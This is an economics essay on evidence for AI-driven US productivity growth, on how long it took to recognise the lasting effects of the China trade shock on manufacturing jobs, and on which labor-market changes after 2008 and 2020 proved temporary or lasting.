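Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, made the best-known argument for an AI effect in the *Financial Times* in February 2026. *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes the main passage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just revised payroll growth down by about 403,000 jobs, while GDP growth had remained strong, at 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. Brynjolfsson called this separation of output from employment the hallmark of productivity growth. He estimated that productivity rose about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average he gave for the previous decade, according to The Decoder.

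Later data weakened this case. The Bureau now puts average productivity growth in 2025 at 2.1 percent, so the rise above 1.4 percent is about half as large as he thought. Revised figures also show that output in the nonfarm business sector, which is narrower than GDP, grew only 1.5 percent in the fourth quarter. The payroll revision could not have contributed much either. The 403,000 jobs were about a quarter of 1 percent of all US payroll jobs, so even if hours fell in proportion, removing them would add only about 0.25 points to productivity.

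Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, was doubtful at the time, writing that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms.

Brynjolfsson has a $400 bet with Gordon on how fast productivity will grow this decade, according to Marketplace (2025). The 2.4 percent growth over the latest year favors Brynjolfsson more than last spring's figures did. But even a high average for the decade will not show how much of the growth came from AI, and finding that out requires comparing industries.

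### Do industries that use AI show faster growth?

If AI caused the pickup, productivity should have accelerated most in the sectors where firms use AI most, such as information, finance and professional services. Syverson compares each sector's contribution to total productivity growth (the sector's productivity growth times its share of all hours worked) in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. He then checks whether the change is larger in sectors where more firms said in 2025 that they use AI.

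Productivity growth sped up more in sectors where more firms had adopted AI, but with so few sectors, the relationship could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, because its productivity growth sped up a great deal although few retailers had adopted AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance, but Syverson describes dropping it as living dangerously. Half of his later period also came before ChatGPT's release, so the comparison includes any effects the pandemic had on office work and shopping.

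In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) of the Kansas City Fed look only at the period since late 2022. They find that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but a small set of industries accounts for most of the gains, and AI adoption explains little of how industries' contributions have changed. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, have to infer AI's effect because the Bureau of Economic Analysis accounts have no separate entry for it. In their baseline model, AI raises productivity and saves on inputs.

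High-AI industries may have been growing faster all along, so their faster growth alone doesn't show that AI caused it. To check for such a pre-trend, Soto and colleagues sort industries into three groups by AI exposure. Productivity appears to grow faster in the high-exposure group, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent over time. Soto and colleagues would treat a widening gap between the high- and low-exposure groups as early evidence of an effect.

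The information sector, which includes software and publishing, may be the first place where this is happening. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster since the arrival of generative AI than it usually does, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. But even a large change in one sector may not show up nationally. By Syverson's measure, a sector with 2 percent of all hours would need its annual productivity growth to rise by 35 percentage points to explain the rise in national growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent by itself.

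Company executives are more certain that AI is raising productivity than the statistics justify. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that they increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls. They have a reason to do so, because investors like to hear that large spending on AI is paying off.

Controlled experiments give the strongest evidence that AI makes some workers faster. Soto and colleagues note that these experiments consistently find gains, but mostly for single tasks. If a programmer writes code 10 percent faster but still waits just as long for someone to review it, the firm may gain very little.

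### The J-curve

Brynjolfsson explains the delay in the gains with the productivity J-curve, which he developed with Syverson and Daniel Rock. To get much out of a technology such as electricity or the computer, firms have to train workers, redesign processes and reorganize. This work is an investment because it lets the firm produce more later, but official statistics rarely count it as one. For example, GDP includes an office building that a company's employees put up, but if the same employees reorganize the company around AI instead, the statistics count their hours and not what they produce.

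How much this distorts productivity growth depends on how fast the uncounted investment is growing. Let it make up a share $s$ of true output and grow at rate $g_I$, while measured output grows at rate $g_Y$. True output then grows at $(1-s)\,g_Y + s\,g_I$, so

$$\text{true growth} - \text{measured growth} = s\,(g_I - g_Y)$$

Hours worked are the same whether or not the investment is counted, so measured labor productivity growth is too low by the same amount as measured output growth. If the uncounted investment is 1 percent of output and grows 40 percent a year while measured output grows 2.5 percent, official figures understate productivity growth by almost 0.4 points. Once the investment grows no faster than the rest of the economy, this understatement disappears. Measured growth then rises by almost 0.4 points even if true growth hasn't changed, and economists would see a shift that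 comes only from how the statistics are compiled.

A second error in TFP works in the opposite direction. The finished reorganization helps produce output for years, but it is not measured as an input, so its contribution is attributed to TFP. Measured TFP growth is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high later, which gives the curve its shape.

Brynjolfsson believes the US is now moving from the theory's investment phase to what he calls the harvest phase. Syverson, who helped develop the theory, thinks it is too early to know with much precision where AI is on the curve. They found that for earlier technologies the understatement could last well over a decade and accumulate to more than 10 percent of productivity.

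This makes the J-curve hard to test with national data. The theory predicts slow measured growth during the investment phase and fast growth during the harvest phase, so neither would count against it unless we knew in advance when the investment phase should end. The same problem limits what the regime-switching models can detect. The Cleveland Fed notes that if the official figures understate productivity growth by a constant amount, its model should still get the timing of shifts right. But the understatement may have grown since 2005 because of the rise in software and other intangible investment, and if so, the model may already have missed a return to faster growth.

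## When did it become clear that lost manufacturing jobs would not return?

By about 2007 it was fairly clear that most of the US factory jobs lost since 2000 would not return, because a whole economic expansion had passed without bringing them back. It took economists until 2012 to credibly estimate how much of the loss came from Chinese imports, and until 2021 to show that the hardest-hit places had still not recovered.

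### A falling share and a falling number

Manufacturing's share of US jobs was shrinking long before the number of factory jobs fell. Pierce and Schott (2016) report in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* that manufacturing employment fluctuated around 18 million from 1965 to 2000. Total payroll employment more than doubled over those years, from about 61 million to 132 million, so manufacturing's share fell from over a quarter to about 13 percent.

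Between March 2001 and March 2007, the number of manufacturing jobs also fell, by 18 percent or about three million, and it has stayed below 14 million since. An economist who watched only manufacturing's share of employment would have seen an old decline speed up and missed the level shift in the number of jobs, which had been roughly stable for 35 years.

Manufacturing output kept growing, so it did not indicate that the job losses would be permanent. The sector's real value added (its output minus the materials and services it buys) grew 2.8 percent a year after 2000, compared with an average of 3.7 percent from 1948 to 2000.

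### The jobless recovery of 2001–03

Factory jobs began to fall in the recession of March to November 2001, and factories normally cut jobs in a recession and rehire afterward. Their failure to rehire this time hardly stood out, because total payrolls were shrinking too. By mid-2003, GDP had risen 4.5 percent from its low, but payrolls were still falling. There was also a recent reason to be patient, since hiring had stalled for about 18 months after the 1990–91 recession and then the longest expansion of the postwar period followed.

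In August 2003, Groshen and Potter argued in *Has Structural Change Contributed to a Jobless Recovery?* that many of the lost jobs would never return. Their first piece of evidence was that temporary layoffs, in which a worker expects to be recalled, had added very little to unemployment in 2001. In the four recessions before 1990, such layoffs had pushed unemployment up, and recalls had then brought it down quickly.

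Their second piece of evidence came from sorting about 70 industries:

1. Measure each industry's job growth during the recession and during the following 12 months.
2. Subtract the average for all industries in each period.
3. If the two results have opposite signs, call the industry's change cyclical. If they have the same sign, call it structural.

By this measure, industries undergoing structural change had about half of all employment in the downturns of the mid-1970s and early 1980s, 57 percent in the early 1990s and 79 percent in 2001–03.

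The sorting method can misclassify a slow recovery as a structural loss. Suppose the average industry loses 1 percent of its jobs in the recession and 0.5 percent in the next year, while a machinery maker loses 6 percent and then 3 percent before rehiring everyone in the third year. The machinery maker does worse than average in both periods, so the method classifies its losses as structural even though every job comes back. Groshen and Potter conceded in a note that only more data could rule out "slower than usual employment adjustments".

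The layoff evidence was also ambiguous. Groshen and Potter themselves point out that firms had begun to use staffing agencies to handle swings in demand, and that agency jobs made up 39 percent of the payroll losses in the recession. A factory can cut agency workers temporarily without the cut being recorded as a temporary layoff.

Other economists doubted the conclusion at the time. The Chicago Fed's *Can Sectoral Labor Reallocation Explain the Jobless Recovery?* (2003) found that shifts between broad industries could not adequately explain the weak job growth. The Congressional Research Service listed weak demand and productivity growth as possible explanations, along with structural change.

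Total payrolls resumed growing in the autumn of 2003 and passed their old peak in early 2005, so the overall shortage of jobs was mostly due to a slow recovery. Factory jobs did not recover, and well over half of the loss between 2001 and 2007 came after the recession ended. Even if 98 percent of a shock carried over from each month to the next, only about a quarter of the recession's effect should have remained by March 2007. The share of working-age people with factory jobs rose in the expansions of the 1970s and 1980s but fell in the expansion after 2001, so someone comparing them could have suspected by 2005 that the lost jobs would not return.

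Groshen and Potter's method could not have shown which changes would last. It counted mortgage brokers' hiring as a structural gain, but the housing bust reversed that gain a few years later. The method also did not identify a cause. Groshen and Potter suggested three explanations, which were earlier overinvestment, better economic policy and leaner management. A New York Fed article on New York State in 2004 named trade and new technology as reasons for the loss of factory jobs, but did not estimate how much each had contributed.

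### How Autor, Dorn and Hanson isolated the effect of Chinese imports

US imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, in constant dollars. National data can't show how many jobs this cost, because the technology bust, the recession and much else happened at the same time. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, instead compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a local labor market. They measured each zone's exposure by what its workers made:

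$$\text{exposure}_i = \sum_j \frac{L_{ij}}{L_j}\times\frac{\Delta M_j}{L_i}$$

Here $L_{ij}$ is the number of people in zone $i$ who work in industry $j$, $L_j$ is the industry's national employment, $\Delta M_j$ is the growth in US imports of the industry's products from China, and $L_i$ is the zone's total employment. Suppose US furniture makers employ 100,000 people and imports of Chinese furniture grow by $1 billion. A zone with 5,000 of those workers is assigned 5 percent of the growth, or $50 million. If the zone has 50,000 workers in all, furniture adds $1,000 per worker to its exposure.

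Most of the variation in exposure to Chinese imports comes from which goods a zone made, since manufacturing's share of local jobs explains less than a quarter of it. Autor and colleagues also controlled for that share, so they in effect compared furniture towns with towns that made goods China didn't export.

US imports from China are a flawed measure of Chinese competition, because they also rise when Americans want more of a product. A boom in furniture sales would raise both imports and employment at US furniture makers, which would hide some of the harm. Autor and colleagues therefore predicted each zone's exposure from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, and from the zone's industry mix ten years earlier. If all these countries start buying more Chinese furniture at once, Chinese factories have probably become more competitive.

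This correction raised the estimated loss of factory employment from 0.17 to 0.60 percent of the working-age population for each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade. The table shows where those workers went.

| Share of working-age population | Change per $1,000 of exposure (points) |
|---|---|
| Employed in manufacturing | −0.60 |
| Employed elsewhere | −0.18 |
| Unemployed | +0.22 |
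| Outside the labor force | +0.55 |

The drop in employment outside manufacturing could be due to chance, but there was no sign that other local employers took on the displaced workers. About three-quarters of the fall in employment was people leaving the labor force, so anyone watching only unemployment would have missed most of it. Wages also fell about 0.8 percent, but only outside manufacturing.

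When the estimate is applied to the whole country, Chinese imports account for 55 percent of the decline in the factory employment rate from 2000 to 2007. Autor and colleagues prefer a figure of 26 percent, or 982,000 jobs, because only about half of the variation in import growth came from China's rising competitiveness rather than from demand.

They also found that the zones that would later face the most Chinese competition had lost factory jobs at about the same rate as other zones in the 1980s, and had done better than other zones in the 1970s. The later fall therefore did not just continue an older local decline. But Autor and colleagues could not rule out that automation had weakened labor-intensive industries in all rich countries at once, and that this had drawn in Chinese goods.

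### Pierce and Schott's policy change

Pierce and Schott reached a similar conclusion with a design that did not depend on measuring imports. The US had charged low tariffs on Chinese goods since 1980, but only under a waiver that the president had to renew each year. Without the waiver, the average tariff would have jumped from 4 to 37 percent. The House of Representatives voted on revoking the waiver every year from 1990 to 2001. In October 2000 Congress passed a law making the low rates permanent.

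Importers paid the same tariffs as before, but they no longer faced the risk of a sudden increase. The tariff on toys could have risen to 70 percent. A Mattel representative told Congress that the risk might be small but the consequences would be catastrophic. With the threat gone, US firms had more reason to invest in moving production to China.

The size of the threat differed by industry, and 79 percent of the variation came from tariff rates set in 1930. The troubles of particular industries around 2000 can't have influenced those rates. Pierce and Schott used them in a difference-in-differences comparison:

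$$\ln(\text{employment}_{it}) = \theta\,(\text{after}_t \times \text{gap}_i) + \text{industry}_i + \text{year}_t + \text{controls}$$

The gap is the threatened tariff minus the actual one, and "after" equals one from 2001 on. The year terms remove anything that affected all industries equally, such as the average effect of the recession. The controls account for other possible causes, including the technology bust and the decline of unions.

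Their estimate of $\theta$ is −0.47, which means an industry with a gap of 40 percentage points lost about 8 percent more of its jobs than one with a gap of 23 points. Employment fell by an average of about 14 percent across manufacturing, relative to a hypothetical industry that never faced the threat.

Pierce and Schott estimated the relationship between permanent low US tariffs on Chinese goods and manufacturing job losses separately for each year. It was statistically insignificant until after 2001 and then grew steadily. They found no such relationship in the European Union, which had given China permanent low tariffs in 1980. This is evidence against automation as the whole explanation, because European factories could buy the same machines.

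### Did the affected places recover?

Readers of this research in 2013 could not have known whether the damage would last, because the import surge had barely ended. Earlier evidence suggested that it would fade. In 1992, Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Katz found that when a US state lost jobs, its unemployment and participation rates returned to normal within about five to seven years, mainly because people moved away, although the number of jobs stayed lower. The surge in Japanese imports between 1975 and 1985 was also an encouraging precedent, since later research found no effect on local employment rates.

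In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) could test whether places recover once a trade shock stops growing, because the surge in imports from China had leveled off. China supplied 23.4 percent of US manufacturing imports in 2010 and 23.6 percent in 2018. If places do recover, the gap between exposed and unexposed zones should have narrowed over those years.

It hardly became clear that the lost jobs would not return. For each percentage point that Chinese goods gained in US market share over a decade, the factory employment rate was 1.45 points lower by 2007, 1.90 points lower by 2015 and 1.79 points lower by 2019. Total employment was still down 1.74 points in 2019. That estimate is imprecise (the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.3 to 3.2 points), and the estimate from household survey data is 1.23 points. On either estimate, most of the lost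 factory work had not been replaced.

Few people moved away. The only groups whose numbers clearly fell in exposed zones were immigrants and US-born adults aged 25 to 39. Places with many college graduates did recover, and their gains in other sectors eventually more than made up for the lost factory jobs. This may explain why the Japanese surge had so little lasting effect, since the zones it affected had been richer and better educated.

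In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) use records on individual workers and find that hiring outside manufacturing more than made up for the lost factory jobs in exposed places after 2010. But these jobs went almost entirely to young adults and to immigrants taking their first US jobs. Few former factory workers moved into them. Most stayed where they were, kept working and never fully regained their earnings.

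The share of people with jobs in these places also remained low, *Places versus People* (2025) reports, even though the number of jobs recovered. This is nearly the opposite of what Blanchard and Katz had found. *Places versus People* also shows that fewer people moved into or out of the exposed areas through 2019, so migration did not help either. Whether the shock was temporary therefore depends on whether one measures a town's jobs, its employment rate or the earnings of the people who worked in its factories in 2000.

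### Objections to the China shock research

Critics mostly accept that exposed places did worse than others, but dispute what this means for the country as a whole. The think tank AEI argues that readers have widely misunderstood the research, which compares places with each other and does not measure the overall effect of trade with China. Suppose factory employment falls 3 percent in an exposed zone and 1 percent in an unexposed one. The 2-point difference equals the effect of imports only if imports did not affect the second zone. If cheap Chinese parts saved 1 percent of the jobs there, both zones would have lost 2 percent without imports, and imports caused only 1 point of the exposed zone's loss.

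Autor and colleagues acknowledged this problem in both papers. In 2021 they tested whether shocks to nearby and large zones spilled over, and found only small, imprecise effects. This makes large spillovers between neighboring zones less likely, but it provides little evidence about effects that reach every zone equally, such as cheaper goods or a change in interest rates. In her comment on the 2021 paper, Bertrand (2021) questioned how much of the national decline in manufacturing the China shock explains, while accepting that it did long-lasting damage to some communities. The 26 and 55 percent figures are therefore less certain than the local results.

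Economists also note that trade lowered prices for consumers everywhere. Autor and colleagues cite models that show a small overall gain for the US, but reply that many zones ended up with lower real incomes even with high estimates of the price effect. US manufacturing exports to China grew by only $71 billion between 2000 and 2012, while imports grew by $292 billion, and Feenstra, Ma and Xu found no effect of these exports on US factory employment. Germany did better because it sold China cars and machine tools. Gains to consumers help show whether trade was worthwhile, but they do not show whether the factory jobs would come back.

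The hardest objection to settle is that automation caused the job losses, an obvious explanation if output keeps rising while employment falls. Autor and colleagues found that zones with more routine work lost more factory jobs, but controlling for this barely changed the estimated effect of imports. An explanation based on automation must also account for why employment fell when it did, since factories had been automating for decades while employment stayed near 18 million.

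The two causes are hard to separate because one can lead to the other. Pierce and Schott found that US plants exposed to the policy change survived partly by using more equipment per worker, so some of the automation may itself have been a response to China. Fort, Pierce and Schott (2018), in *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, conclude that the data support both explanations and that it is difficult to estimate how much each contributed overall.

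### How long recognition took

| Date | What happened or became known | Years since 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Factory jobs begin to fall; China joins the World Trade Organization in December | 0 |
| August 2003 | Groshen and Potter judge most industry changes to be structural | 2 |
| March 2007 | Factory jobs are 18 percent below their March 2001 level, late in an expansion | 6 |
| 2012 | Working papers on both China shock designs are available | 11 |
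| 2021 | Autor and colleagues show that local losses lasted through 2019 | 20 |
| 2025 | Worker records show that the new jobs went mostly to other people | 24 |

A lack of data explains only part of the 11 years it took to identify the cause. Pierce and Schott first circulated their paper in December 2012, but the effect in their yearly estimates became significant soon after 2001. Someone with the same idea could probably have found the effect by the mid-2000s. Economists also already knew that import competition could destroy factory jobs. In 2006, Bernard, Jensen and Schott used data ending in 1997 to show that plants facing more imports from low-wage countries were more likely to close.

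The wait for evidence that the job losses were permanent was harder to avoid. The shock stopped growing around 2010, and nobody could test whether the affected places would then recover until several more years had passed.

### What carries over to AI

As in 2001, a lasting change caused by AI could begin during an ordinary slowdown and look like part of it. Economists can again compare more and less exposed groups, now usually occupations, and the methods that took a decade to develop for Chinese imports already exist. They will again struggle to estimate the national effect from the difference between groups. *On the persistence of the China shock* (Brookings, 2021) quotes Autor and colleagues' view that job loss is presumably just as scarring for workers when technology causes it.

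The cause will be harder to measure for AI than it was for Chinese imports. Customs officials record imports product by product, but nobody keeps comparable records of the work that AI does, so researchers rely on exposure scores and surveys. AI also has no equivalent of the 1930 tariffs, which set the size of the threat to each industry long before the policy changed. Researchers could use AI use in other rich countries the way Autor and colleagues used those countries' imports from China. But interest rates rose in most of those countries at about the time ChatGPT came out, so a common shock would be hard to rule out.

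AI models are also still improving quickly. Until their effect on work levels off, economists can't run the kind of test they ran in 2021, after Chinese imports had plateaued. Until then, a growing gap between exposed and unexposed workers could mean either slow adjustment or a growing shock.

AI also affects different people, since it can do much of the work of college graduates. Places with many graduates were the ones that recovered from the China shock, which is some reason for optimism, but the new jobs in exposed places went largely to young people starting their careers. If AI reduces entry-level hiring in particular, that kind of recovery will be slower.

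## Which apparent breaks after 2008 and 2020 faded, and which lasted?

Most of the apparent breaks faded. Unemployment eventually fell below its pre-2008 level, which could not have happened if a lasting skills mismatch had caused most of the rise. However, many people who lost work in that recession were still out of the labor force years later. After 2020, unemployment and job vacancies returned close to their old levels and online retail returned to its old trend, but remote work and faster business formation lasted.

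### Uneven job losses in an ordinary recession

In 1982, the economist David Lilien argued that shifts in demand between sectors caused at least half of the postwar swings in US unemployment. His evidence was that unemployment was higher when job growth was more uneven across sectors. A steelworker who loses his job needs time to find work in a hospital, so a faster shift from factories to services should temporarily raise unemployment, and stimulating overall demand would do little to reduce it.

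Abraham and Katz (1986), in *Cyclical Unemployment*, showed that an ordinary recession produces the same pattern. Suppose service jobs normally grow 3 percent a year and factory jobs 1 percent, and that when GDP growth is 1 point below trend, these rates fall by 0.5 and 1.5 points. Lilien measured unevenness by the standard deviation of job growth across sectors. For two sectors of equal size, that is half the gap between their growth rates, so here it rises from 1 point to 1.5.

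| GDP growth | Growth in service jobs (percent) | Growth in factory jobs (percent) | Unevenness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point above trend | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| On trend | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 points below trend | 1.0 | −5.0 | 3.0 |

Unevenness triples in the recession, yet the factories will rehire once demand recovers. This happens in real data only if the slow-growing sectors are also the most cyclical. Abraham and Katz found that they were, with a correlation of −0.52 between trend growth and cyclical sensitivity across 11 US sectors in 1949–80. Unevenness can also rise in recessions because cutting jobs quickly costs firms less than adding them quickly.

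Abraham and Katz proposed using vacancies to tell the two explanations apart. If demand moves from factories to hospitals, unemployment and hospitals' job openings both rise, whereas openings fall if demand falls everywhere. The US had no long national series on vacancies at the time, so they used newspaper help-wanted advertising per job. By their estimates, a typical rise in unevenness (one standard deviation) went with about 0.7 percentage points more unemployment and 9 percent less advertising in the same year. British vacancy data gave a similar result. Falling demand therefore explained the pattern better than reallocation.

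Their result concerns the swings in unemployment, and reallocation may still account for much of its average level. *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered* measures reallocation by how far industries' stock returns diverge. It attributes about 40 percent of unemployment to reallocation on average, but finds that cyclical shocks better explain much of the variation over time. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, describe another approach by George Neumann and Robert Topel, who looked only at slow movements in each sector's share of employment. This comes closer to measuring a lasting change, but it requires many years of data.

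### The logic of the Beveridge curve

The vacancy test relies on the Beveridge curve, the relationship between unemployment and job vacancies. Ignoring people who enter or leave the labor force, unemployment is steady when as many people lose jobs as find them:

$$s\,(1-u) = A\sqrt{u\,v}$$

Here $u$ is the unemployment rate, $v$ is the vacancy rate and $s$ is the share of workers who lose their jobs each month. $A$ is matching efficiency, which measures how many hires result from a given number of job seekers and openings. Suppose $s$ is 3 percent and $A$ is 0.736.

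| Vacancy rate | Unemployment rate | Unemployment rate if matching efficiency is 20 percent lower |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 4.6% | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| 3.0% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| 1.5% | 9.1% | 13.1% |

A fall in demand moves the economy along the Beveridge curve, with fewer vacancies and more unemployment. When job seekers and openings match less well, the curve shifts outward, and unemployment is higher at the same vacancy rate. A skills mismatch would cause this shift, as would anything else that makes the unemployed slower to take jobs or firms slower to fill them. Some of these causes can be temporary, so an outward shift can be too.

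The curve is also much steeper when vacancies are high. In the middle column, cutting the vacancy rate from 7.0 to 4.6 percent adds 1.1 points to unemployment, while cutting it from 3.0 to 1.5 percent adds 4.1 points.

### The mismatch argument after 2008

US unemployment rose from an average of 4.6 percent in 2006 to 10 percent in October 2009, and was still around 8 percent three years later. In an August 2010 speech, *Inside the FOMC*, Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, attributed most unemployment to mismatch between workers and jobs and concluded that the Federal Reserve could do little about it. Job openings had risen about 20 percent over the previous year, but unemployment had not fallen. On the pre-2008 Beveridge curve, the latest vacancy rate of 2.2 percent would have gone with unemployment of about 6.5 percent, but the actual rate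 was 9.5 percent.

This calculation shows how far the curve had shifted, but not why. Şahin, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Mismatch Unemployment*, measured mismatch directly. In its simplest form, their method works as follows:

1. Divide the economy into sectors, such as industries, occupations or counties, and find each sector's share of all unemployed people and of all vacancies.
2. Calculate the fraction of hires lost because people search in the wrong sectors:

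$$M = 1 - \sum_i \sqrt{\text{share of unemployed}_i \times \text{share of vacancies}_i}$$

3. Add the lost hires back each month and recalculate the path of unemployment.
4. Subtract this path from the actual one. The difference is unemployment due to mismatch.

Suppose construction has 60 percent of the unemployed but only 20 percent of the vacancies, and health care has the rest. Then $M$ is about 0.09, so mismatch reduces hires by about 9 percent. To give both sectors the same ratio of job seekers to openings, 40 percent of the unemployed would have to switch sectors. Hires fall by much less than 40 percent because both sectors still hire, and each extra applicant adds fewer hires in a sector that already has many applicants. A large imbalance between sectors can therefore explain only a little unemployment.

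Of the 5.4-point rise in unemployment, mismatch between industries accounted for 0.75 points, mismatch between detailed occupations for 1.6, and mismatch between counties for only about 0.1, although many economists had worried that homeowners could not move because they owed more than their houses were worth. Şahin and colleagues conclude that mismatch explains at most a third of the rise. They consider this an upper limit because their benchmark assumes people can change sectors freely. However, the limit applies only to the categories they could measure, and the estimate was higher with detailed occupations than with broad ones.

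Mismatch explained a larger share of the rise in unemployment among people with more education. It accounted for 24 percent of a 2.7-point rise among college graduates, compared with 12 percent of an 8.5-point rise among people who had not finished high school. More education makes people's skills more specialized, though it may also make them more adaptable.

Lazear and Spletzer (2012), in *The United States Labor Market*, argued more broadly that the rise in unemployment was cyclical. They found that nearly all of it came from higher unemployment within industries, rather than from workers shifting toward industries with high unemployment. Construction employed less than a tenth of the workforce but accounted for 19 percent of the rise. It also accounted for 22 percent of the fall between October 2009 and March 2012.

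They also calculated the share of the unemployed who would have to switch industries (40 percent in the example above). It rose from 14 percent in January 2007 to 32 percent in April 2009, and by late 2011 it had returned to its pre-recession level, although unemployment was still above 8 percent. When unemployment reached 10.8 percent in the early 1980s, economists had also discussed a permanently higher natural rate, but unemployment had fallen below 4 percent by 2000.

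A mismatch index can fall even if the old jobs never come back, because it falls whether unemployed factory workers get their jobs back, find work elsewhere or stop looking. Lazear and Spletzer's index also fell in the mid-2000s, when the lost factory jobs did not return. In the recovery from 2009, the number of unemployed construction workers fell by 787,000 while construction lost another 480,000 jobs, so many of these workers must have changed industries or left the labor force.

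### What the recovery showed

Unemployment returned to its 2006 average around the end of 2016 and reached 3.5 percent in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If a lasting mismatch between workers and jobs had caused 3 percentage points of unemployment, labor shortages should have driven up wages and prices long before then. But inflation stayed near or below the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target for most of the decade.

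Kocherlakota changed his mind earlier. In *Two Kinds of Monetary Policymaking Errors* (2016), he writes that his concerns about mismatch were "largely misplaced". Inflation had begun to soften in 2011, and by 2012 new research had found little evidence of mismatch. In September 2012 he proposed keeping interest rates extremely low until unemployment fell to 5.5 percent, as long as inflation stayed close to the target.

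He did correctly predict in 2010 that unemployment would stay above 8 percent into 2012. But a slow cyclical recovery and a lasting mismatch implied nearly the same path for unemployment over those two years, so his forecast's accuracy was not evidence for his diagnosis. The two explanations had different implications for inflation.

The recession also did lasting damage that did not show up in the unemployment rate. Yagan calculates that these lasting effects account for over half of the decline in US employment between 2007 and 2015 that aging does not explain. In an earlier version of the paper, Yagan found that the effect evidently came from people leaving the labor force. It was larger among older and lower-paid workers.

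Rinz (2019), in *Did Timing Matter*, tracked workers by birth year for ten years after the recession began. Younger workers' employment recovered faster than older workers', but younger workers had the largest earnings losses, up to 13 percent, partly because they remained less likely to work for high-paying employers.

By early 2020, about 80 percent of Americans aged 25 to 54 had jobs, roughly the same share as in 2007. So even the fall in employment had largely faded for that age group after 12 years. But many of the people who lost work in 2008 were over 54 by then, and younger people had replaced them in the statistics, so this does not show that those who lost work recovered.

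### Forecasts and outcomes after 2020

Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2020), in *COVID-19 Is Also a Reallocation Shock*, made some of the best-known early predictions about what would last. Firms told them in April 2020 that about 23 percent of their pandemic layoffs were permanent. Many layoffs that firms regard as temporary never end in a recall, so Barrero and colleagues raised the forecast to a third or more. They had first estimated 42 percent in May, and their June presentation gave a range of 32 to 42 percent.

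Barrero and colleagues also added up firms' own employment forecasts to measure how many jobs would move between firms. If growing firms expect to add 5 jobs per 100 and shrinking firms expect to cut 8, the total is 13. Subtracting the 3 that reflect the fall in overall employment leaves 10, which count as reallocation. This measure rose from 1.5 percent of employment in January 2020 to 5.4 percent by April. Because new jobs had usually appeared a year or more after old ones disappeared, the researchers expected a drawn-out recovery.

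The table compares the pandemic extremes with later figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau. For remote work, the later figures come from surveys by the same three economists.

| Outcome | Before the pandemic | Extreme | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 3.5% (February 2020) | 14.8% (April 2020) | 3.9% (December 2021) |
| Share of workdays at home | 7% (2019) | about 60% (May 2020) | 28% (mid-2023) |
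| Online share of retail sales | 11% (2019) | about 16% (spring 2020) | about 16% (2024) |
| Applications to start a business | 3.5 million (2019) | 5.4 million (2021) | over 5 million (2024) |
| Job vacancy rate | about 4.5% (early 2020) | over 7% (March 2022) | about 4.5% (late 2024) |

Unemployment fell back below 4 percent in under two years after the 2020 spike, so the predicted slow recovery did not happen. A smaller rise after 2008 had taken about seven years to reverse. The forecast of permanent layoffs could still have been right, because people who never return to their old employers can find other jobs quickly when many firms are hiring.

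Barrero and colleagues were right that remote work would last, but they underestimated how much of it would. In May 2020, firms expected the share of full workdays at home to rise from 5 percent before the pandemic to about 15 percent afterward. The share settled at almost twice that. The later figures come from surveys of workers instead of firms, however, so the two are not strictly comparable.

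Online retail is harder to classify because its share of sales was much higher in 2024 than in 2019, but about where the earlier trend would have put it. The share had been growing by almost 1 point a year before the pandemic, and at that rate it would have reached nearly 16 percent by 2024. During the pandemic it rose by several years' worth of growth in a few months, then fell as stores reopened, and later growth only caught up with the old trend. The e-commerce company Shopify had expanded because it assumed the jump was permanent. In July 2022 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, admitted that this assumption had been wrong and cut about a tenth of the staff. Many other technology firms also found that they had hired too many people.

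In 2020, Barrero and colleagues gave similar reasons for expecting both changes to last. Millions of people had tried something new, and some would like it. The results may have differed because most shoppers could already buy online in 2019, so they learned little from the pandemic. Remote work requires employers and colleagues to change at the same time, which few had been willing to try before they had to. Firms had also invested in equipment for it, and most workers said they were more productive at home than they had expected.

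Early data on business formation in 2020 were misleading. In late March and April, applications from businesses likely to hire workers were 20 to 38 percent lower than a year before. By June they were above the previous year's level, and total applications have since remained far above their 2019 level. However, an application only shows an intention to start a business, and many of these businesses never employ anyone.

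### The 2022 dispute over vacancies

By early 2022, unemployment was close to its pre-pandemic level but job vacancies were far higher than before the pandemic, so the Beveridge curve had shifted outward again. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to reduce inflation, and economists disagreed about how many people would lose their jobs as a result.

Olivier Blanchard, Alex Domash and Lawrence Summers argued in *Bad News for the Fed from the Beveridge Space* (2022) that the natural rate of unemployment had risen because matching had become less efficient and reallocation had increased. They also pointed out that in earlier US episodes, vacancies had never fallen far without a large rise in unemployment.

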